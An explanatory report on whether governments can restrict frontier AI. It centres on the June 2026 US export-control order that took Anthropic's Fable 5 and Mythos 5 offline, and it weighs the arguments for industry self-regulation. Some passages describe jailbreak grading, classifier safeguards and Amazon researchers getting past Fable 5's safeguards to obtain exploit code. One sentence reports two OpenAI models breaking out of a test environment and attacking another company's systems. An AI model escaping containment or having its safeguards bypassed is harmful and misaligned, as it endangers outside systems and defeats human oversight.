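# Whether governments can stop or restrict frontier AI, and what that shows about industry self-regulation

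## How frontier models are supplied and what a government can order

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train them and mostly sell access over the internet to businesses, public bodies and individuals. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, and within hours the company had switched off two of its models for every customer in the world. This shows that a government can stop a model, at least sometimes, although people inside and outside these companies have often argued that developers are beyond ordinary regulation because the technology is too new, changes too fast and is too hard for officials to understand. Whether the law allowed the government's action, whether it made anyone safer and whether the company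 was treated fairly are separate questions, and the answers depend partly on how a model gets from its developer to its users.

### From the training run to the user

A developer trains a model by processing a very large body of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips, linked together in data centres, for weeks or months. The training program adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to improve its answers. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

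Companies commonly rent computing power in somebody else's data centre, so a developer does not have to own the chips it uses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the customer in such an arrangement uses the chips without receiving any hardware, software or technology. The company that trains a model, the owner of the chips and the eventual users can therefore be in three countries with different laws.

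Release often happens in stages. Staff and outside testers first try to make the model misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch. A developer may then let in a few chosen partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). At first, only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies could test it (Mondaq, 2026). Two successors followed on 9 June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the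 version for the general public (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*).

Most customers use a hosted model, which runs on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they never hold the weights. An analyst writing about OpenAI and Anthropic in Tech Policy Press points out that the servers are typically in the United States and the weights stay there, so only access to the capability crosses the border. Another Tech Policy Press article contrasts this with the discrete transfers of identifiable items that lawmakers designed export controls to cover. The developer of a hosted model can still watch for misuse, add filters, or switch the model off. With Fable 5, Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks,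 which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block.

The alternative is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on machines they choose and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. A government can restrict a hosted model through the company that runs it, but once the weights are public, it has to restrict the chips or the individual users instead.

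### What a state can order

The instruments available to a government are fairly few:

- A licence requirement for exports. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, its own foreign employees included, could have its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.
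- A ban on release, either outright or until an official gives clearance. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of President Trump's June executive order on AI would have made vetting before release mandatory.
- Withdrawal of a model already on sale. A report that California's governor commissioned proposes emergency shutdown orders for cases of imminent catastrophe, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe.
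- Exclusion from public contracts. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove all Anthropic products, a dispute that National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) follows through the courts.
- A duty to disclose or to submit to audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, obliges large developers to publish the safety framework they follow; Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examines how the state is carrying it out.
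- A fine. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An order's legal form can be a poor guide to its practical effect. In June, the Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, sends to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public rulemaking. Although the letter formally imposed a licence requirement, Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export ban. For customers it amounted to a withdrawal, because Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign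 nationals from other users and so shut both models off for everyone. BIS has since used a more conventional licence rule for hardware. From 19 November, the rule covers advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Governments also get developers to restrict models by asking. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, was meant to formalise such requests. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs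 agencies to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

Major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, an evident weakness that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Critics doubt that developers are free to decline, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Outsiders have had trouble checking that judgement against the framework's text, which the administration had still not released when Conner wrote about it in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

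### Four questions about any order

People who argue over whether governments "can" stop frontier AI often mean different things by the word. One meaning is legal authority, which a state has if a law in force, whether or not it is about AI, gives it the power it claims. thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* reproduces a statement from around the time of the June executive order in which Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department stepped in under export law. The order had left that route open, because although section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give a department.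 Whether export law covers a hosted model is a harder question.

An order is enforceable if the state can make people comply with it in practice. This depends largely on whether there is someone to give the order to. A company with offices, staff and servers in the country has strong reasons to obey, while an unknown person abroad who has downloaded a model has very few.

An order is effective if complying with it reduces the risk that prompted it. Anthropic objected in June partly on these grounds, arguing that other publicly sold models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, removing one product did little to reduce the danger.

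A government uses this power fairly if it follows known rules, gives reasons, treats like cases alike and lets the company answer. Anthropic said in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Both could be right, since a procedure can satisfy the statute and still be a bad one. A June issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* described a wider pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In remarks repeated by Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if the government helps choose early-access partners, it could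 use that role against companies in conflict with the administration.

Whether an order is lawful, whether it can be enforced and whether it reduces the danger are separate questions, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a company called Northlight publishes the weights of a model that helps amateurs break into the control systems of waterworks, and that a statute plainly lets a minister order dangerous software off the market. The minister orders everyone who downloaded the weights to delete their copies. The order is lawful, but nobody can enforce it because nobody knows who has the weights. The minister then orders only that Northlight take the weights off its own website. Northlight complies the same afternoon, so this order is fully enforced, but the waterworks are in as much danger as before because the downloaded copies are still in use.

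If Northlight hosted the model instead, and no other model could do the same harm, an order to switch it off would remove the danger within the hour. But the minister would have no power to give that order if the statute covered only software sold on disks. If the statute did cover hosted models, the order would be lawful, enforceable and effective. Northlight could still rightly call it unfair if the minister had given a rival three months to repair the same flaw a year earlier, but gave Northlight an hour and no reasons just after its director had criticised him in the press.

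### Who writes the rules and who can enforce them

An order to a single company is the bluntest form of government control. Most industries operate under standing rules, and who can compel a company to follow them matters a great deal.

Under self-regulation, an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules, and no outside body can compel compliance. American auditing came close to this until 2002. The accountants' professional association wrote the auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 follows the older model. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report, reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an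 independent oversight committee, and that President Trump called the deal morally binding. But an auditor hired by a company has no power to make it act on the findings. The lack of compulsion was deliberate. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Under co-regulation, companies write the detailed rules, but a public authority can check and enforce them. An American airline, for example, draws up its own safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find the system acceptable and can penalise an airline that does not follow it. Similarly, under SB 53 a developer writes its own safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer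 breaks it. Trahan's proposal for federal law goes further. Companies would publish and follow safety frameworks, accredited private bodies would place staff inside the laboratories to check that they do, and federal and state regulators could enforce and update the frameworks.

Under direct regulation, a public authority writes the rules and may also require permission in advance. The standard example is medicine, where a drug company runs its own trials but may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence and approved it. An "FDA for AI" was under discussion in Washington in the weeks before the June executive order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that section 3(c) of the order ruled this out. It also notes that the order nonetheless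 sets up a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any mandatory regime would need.

In practice, industries mix these arrangements. The FAA regulates aircraft designs directly by certifying them, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. Congress tightened the rules for that delegation in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

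### Timeline of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announce that they intend to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain | National Law Review |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic's models pose a supply-chain risk | National Law Review |
| April | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview | Mondaq |
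| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | VPNCentral |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement on both models; Anthropic disables them for all users | Mayer Brown; Anthropic |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations | Stratfor |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms a limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Stratfor |
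| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework but does not publish it | Center for American Progress |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside one supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic | National Law Review |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds another, made under a different statute, by two votes to one | National Law Review |
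| 29 September | The White House presents an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies | Robles |
| October | President Trump announces a federal task force on "super intelligence" under Jay Clayton | iDNES.cz |
| 18 November | California publishes the report that proposes emergency shutdown orders | Hashim and colleagues |
| 19 November | The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
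| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act | Hashim and colleagues |
| Early December | Federal officials and AI companies discuss how to carry out the accord, with a first meeting of its oversight committee due by 31 January 2027 | iDNES.cz |

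## The argument that frontier AI has to regulate itself

Some people in and around the AI industry argue that the companies building frontier models should write and enforce their own rules, because nobody else could do it competently. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this case on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023. Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) reported his claim that nobody outside the industry knew the technology well enough to say what the "reasonable boundaries" for AI should be. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* also quotes him as saying that "there's no one in the government who could get it right."

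People give five reasons for letting the AI industry regulate itself. They say that officials know too little about AI to regulate it, that AI changes faster than law, that software crosses borders and so escapes national rules, that rules let foreign rivals take the lead, and that companies already have enough reason to be careful.

These premises support three different conclusions. The strongest is that the state *cannot* intervene, meaning it has no way to make a developer change course. Only the premise about borders supports this. A weaker one is that the state cannot intervene *well*, because it will act late, on bad information or against the wrong product. The pace of AI and the ignorance of officials support this, but they do not show that the state is powerless, since an official who understands nothing about a model can still sign an order against it. The third is that the state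 *should not* intervene, even competently, because the costs outweigh the benefits. Foreign rivalry and the companies' own incentives bear on that claim. The worry about rivals assumes that the state has power, since a rule that nobody had to obey would not slow an American company down.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic is a counterexample to the unqualified claim that the state cannot intervene. It does not refute the other two conclusions, and critics of the order cite it as a case of the state intervening badly.

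### Borders

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued after the June order that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track hardware by serial number, inspect the building that houses it and visit later to check that it is still there. With a hosted model, they have nothing to inspect. A user can sign up with an email address, fake a location with a commercial virtual private network and forward the model's answers to anyone abroad.

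The weakness of this argument is that the government does not need to find the users if it can find the developer. According to the same commentary, Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. R Street replies that the government did not get what it asked for, because an order aimed at foreign nationals also took the models away from American users. That is a fair criticism of how precisely a state can aim its orders, but R Street still concedes that the orders work. Whether they would also work on published weights or developers abroad is a factual question with a different answer for each.

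Some people who accept that AI crosses borders still think governments should act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that because models, research and expertise all move globally, countries need compatible standards, starting with credible ones in the United States.

### The pace of change

Scholars of technology law call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relied on a version of it when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early. He thought the industry first needed room to move quickly, and he was content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

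Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same gap in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, whereas Congress can take several years to act at all. Amodei also gives what may be the best evidence for the pacing problem. He has repeatedly seen a fixed list of requirements go wrong in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary set of safety rules. Rules that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work (apparently his illustration rather than a measurement), while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

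A related difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma, often cited in AI policy as a reason to wait, applies to companies as much as to governments. A developer is also unsure early on what its models will do, and later has more money at stake than any official. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can reverse if they turn out to be mistaken, which if anything supports keeping the means to withdraw a model.

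Governments can also act quickly even when legislation is slow, because a legislature can give an agency a general power once and leave it to keep the details up to date, as happens with aircraft and medicines. The counterargument is that officials who can act fast under a broad power can also act carelessly. R Street criticized the June order for arriving on a Friday evening with no notice or published criteria, based on a third party's claim. Amodei grants that governments have "grave powers" and should usually not use them in haste.

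Amodei's solution is to introduce the measures in sequence. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what the dangers would look like or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have addressed the wrong things. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents, on the theory that the disclosures would show legislators what to regulate. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. The risk is that the time for binding rules passes while everyone is still collecting evidence, and Amodei himself worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

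### Who understands the models

In April 2023, before the television interview, Schmidt said that a government response would be "clumsy" because very few officials understood AI, and that he would rather let the industry "try to get its act together" (Fortune, 2023). His description of officials' expertise was reasonable for most governments at the time.

Governments can acquire expertise, though, and the American and British testing of Fable 5 before its launch suggests that they have some. A regulator also does not need to know everything a developer knows. A drug regulator can judge whether trials show that a medicine works without being able to invent it. There are also few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group that studies security risks from new technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that at this scale a government-run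 assessment could be faster than a new market of private assessors.

Defenders of Schmidt's view can answer that skill is not enough, because the developer still decides what outsiders see, and testers who lack time or access will miss things. Amodei, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, similarly argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so regulation is often both burdensome and ineffective. The June order may be an example. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a reported jailbreak was a serious cyber weapon or a few minor flaws that were already known, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the facts still unclear three days later.

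Developers' own understanding has limits too. In the same month that he recommended leaving matters to the industry, Schmidt said he worried that AI systems were becoming too complicated for people to fully understand. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure testing environment and attacked another company's systems, which OpenAI clearly had not expected. If developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do, their advantage over a well-equipped outside tester is smaller than Schmidt supposed. They do know more than outsiders, but that seems a better argument for paying for competent testers and giving them access than for doing without them.

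### Losing to rivals

At the May 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a European-style system of prior government approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". He said that American influence depends on making the products people most want, and that if rules on data, infrastructure or products hold American companies back, customers will turn to a better product from somebody else. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed about pre-approval. He had earlier told the committee that a delay might do lasting damage because technology markets have network effects, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it, so whoever arrives first is hard to displace.

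Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took this further in early August 2026, arguing that no rule should delay the release of American models by even a month (Diario de Pernambuco, *CEO da Meta rejeita apelos para desacelerar o desenvolvimento da IA*, 2026). Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". His company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that frontier models run on, so it gains from speed. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the two men's positions as similar.

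Meta made a related complaint about Europe. On 18 July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, according to Kroet (2025). On the same day, Smith told Reuters (2025) that Microsoft would probably sign. Because two large American companies with much the same rivals judged the code differently, it is hard to treat Meta's refusal as proof that signing would make companies fall behind their competitors.

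The harm a rule does depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead, and the people who make this argument rarely give figures for either. Altman told the senators only that the American lead was not huge. Zuckerberg's own conduct also complicates his claim. Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and he cites the delay with pride. If Meta can survive that, it is hard to see why a one-month delay imposed by law would be ruinous. He could answer that Meta chose the moment and had a particular problem to fix, while a legal waiting period would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. That would be a good reason to keep any review short and aim it at specific dangers, but it would not show that all review is too harmful.

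Lehane disputes the premise, arguing that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. R Street shares Altman's concern about competition with China but thinks unpredictable government orders are the greater danger, because foreign customers who fear losing access overnight will look for other suppliers. If R Street is right, a known procedure could cost American companies less than having none.

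### Whether companies have reason enough to be careful

Zuckerberg gave the fullest recent statement of this premise on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow its pace. He wrote on X that people will not want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that fail to do what they are asked, so a laboratory that neglects this will fall behind. Companies also face liability if their systems cause harm. He also endorsed independent evaluators as good practice and pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

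Competition for customers gives a company reason to prevent failures that hurt its customers, since an agent that deletes its user's files will not sell. It gives the company little reason to prevent harm to people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality. For example, a criminal who asks for help breaking into a hospital's computers wants an agent that does what he asks, as other customers do, but the harm falls on the hospital, which is not the customer.

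Zuckerberg's appeal to liability meets part of this objection, because the hospital could sue. Officials also don't have to guess the right precaution in advance, because a court looks at what went wrong after the event. But liability is a form of public control rather than self-regulation, since legislatures and judges make the rules and courts compel payment. It also works poorly against the largest harms, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it doesn't always make companies careful enough. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* notes that Meta had faced several liability lawsuits in recent months over matters other than AI.

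Schmidt and Zuckerberg both want the industry to regulate itself, but they disagree about how competition affects safety. According to Fortune (2023), Schmidt wanted the leading companies to promise one another not to race to the bottom, which makes sense only if competition tends to weaken safety. Zuckerberg thinks competition strengthens it and sees no need for a pact. Schmidt has also doubted that a pact would work, and MIT Sloan quotes him asking how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were nonetheless exploring a joint standards body in September 2026.

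### What theorists of regulation propose

Two months after Schmidt's interview, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate by ordinary means because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, released models are hard to make reliably safe, and capabilities spread quickly. They called self-regulation an important first step, but thought governments would have to help create standards and make sure companies meet them. The paper proposes processes for setting standards, duties to register and report to officials, and a means of enforcement, such as a licensing system or a supervisory authority that can impose penalties. It also acknowledges that such a regime could burden innovation and that incumbents could capture it.

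The paper's argument needs only two premises: a careful company bears the burden of its caution while the public shares the benefit, and a promise a company can drop under pressure is worth less than one it has to keep. It does not assume that companies are malicious or that officials are clever.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite worked out how self-regulation and enforcement might fit together. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most dealings take place, the regulator persuades. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to fines, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. Most companies cooperate at the base partly because they know the penalties at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to rule-making, where an industry may begin by regulating itself and face more coercive control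 if it fails. Between self-regulation and that coercive control they put "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules to suit its own operations and the state approves and enforces them. California's SB 53 comes fairly close to this.

The theory suits an industry with a handful of companies that a regulator deals with repeatedly. It suits catastrophic risks less well, because the regulator moves up the pyramid in response to failures, and the first failure might be catastrophic. Tests before release would reduce that problem. Long cooperation between a regulator and a few powerful companies also makes favouritism more likely, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed including public-interest groups in the negotiations and giving them the same information as the regulator.

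### A divided industry

Industry leaders have never agreed on this. In May 2023, while Schmidt was asking government to stay out, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling for regulation. Semafor contrasted Schmidt's tone with Pichai's and Altman's. Altman had just told the Senate that he supported licensing for certain models. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) sets that testimony against his rejection of prior approval two years later, when another party was in power. But when asked in 2025 whether self-regulation was sufficient for the moment, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good", though he feared it could go too far.

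OpenAI's position on regulation kept changing. In August 2025 it warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). By 3 June 2026 it was proposing a federal framework, and MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. On 2 September Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and wanted democratically accountable standards instead.

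Anthropic has asked for more. In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that a qualified third party test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If testing revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its legislative proposals, adds civil penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter two days after the essay appeared. Rozenshtein remarks that the order, which was issued without standards and based on contested facts, was presumably not what Amodei had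 in mind.

### Concession or capture

A company that asks for regulation may be trying to shape it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, partly because it can keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

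The clearest case for suspicion concerns OpenAI and SB 53. In August 2026, a month after its models' attack, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and meet stronger security requirements. By then it had strengthened its own safeguards, at what it called "great cost", so a new mandate would have been hardest on companies that had not. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of a company that sells AI control systems, who warned that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers. Stricter rules would probably bring Kimura customers, so he had little commercial reason to point out their drawbacks. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. OpenAI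 itself had written to Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often cannot.

How much the rules would protect incumbents from competition depends on whom they cover. Anthropic's proposal applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Lehane likewise wants the rules to cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups. A well-funded challenger would still have to comply, but a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an evaluator.

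Another test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but the company lobbied against it in 2025. The four California bills that he endorsed on 9 September had already passed the legislature, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane says that OpenAI had declined to back some of the bills earlier and changed its mind after the recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true, but OpenAI gave up very little by supporting the bills so late.

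The two companies' federal proposals also differ in how much power they would give the government. Anthropic would let the government stop its products. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's critique, which appears to concern OpenAI's June framework, the official evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Understaffing at the agency would therefore not delay releases. Anthropic's offer is harder to explain as a bid for advantage, but the company could still benefit from it. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting when Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism, and a statute with fixed criteria would shield the company from officials who dislike it.

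A weak federal law could still serve the companies' interests if it displaced stronger state laws. Anthropic has said that Congress should override state law only with a statute at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the safety matters the statute covers. Lehane's article describes states creating a baseline for Congress to codify, but includes no such condition.

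## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The government and the company then disagreed about how well those safeguards worked.

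### Before the launch

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, explains the main safeguard, a set of classifiers. These smaller AI systems check each exchange as it happens and block answers that look like potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to refuse some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A programmer with an innocent question about a bug will sometimes be refused, but someone who gets past the classifiers may only get an answer that falls within the margin and would do little harm.

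Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one unlocks something within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although American and British government testers had attacked the model's safeguards before launch. It also said that someone probably would eventually find one, because it suspected that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant.

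The US government's view of the launch is less clear. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the planned date several times and they did not object. The source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* went further, saying Anthropic had received approval to deploy. No law required approval, so officials who kept quiet on 9 June could still act on 12 June, but their silence gave the company some reason to think the launch was acceptable.

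Trust was already low because of the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

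### From Amazon's finding to the letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic promptly. By Herrera and Nolan's account, the White House found out almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with officials about something else and mentioned what his team had found. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every laboratory's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

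S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Digital Today describes one such evaluation, in which the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Both the call and the evaluation could have contributed to the order. But by early Friday afternoon the government was already demanding a withdrawal, so any review of Amazon's findings before that demand took about a day at most.

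The 90-minute deadline mentioned in many reports came from a phone call on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing details. The models were still running when that deadline passed at 2:30 pm, and the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The letter's licence requirement took effect immediately, although The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* attributes the 90-minute deadline to the letter.

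Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited rules about technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. The requirement would last "until further notice".

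Software developer Simon Willison ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:57 pm Eastern time and returned an error at 9:59. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to carry out the order.

### How a rule about foreigners switched off everyone

Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. Its licence requirement covered destinations as well as foreign persons.

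The part of the order about destinations was fairly easy to apply, because Anthropic already blocked its products in China and could presumably have blocked other countries the same way. If the order had covered only destinations, people in the United States could have kept using both models.

The problem came from the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian student in Boston on a visa would therefore need a licence, while her American flatmate on the same internet connection would not. A connection shows roughly where a user is but not her nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time.

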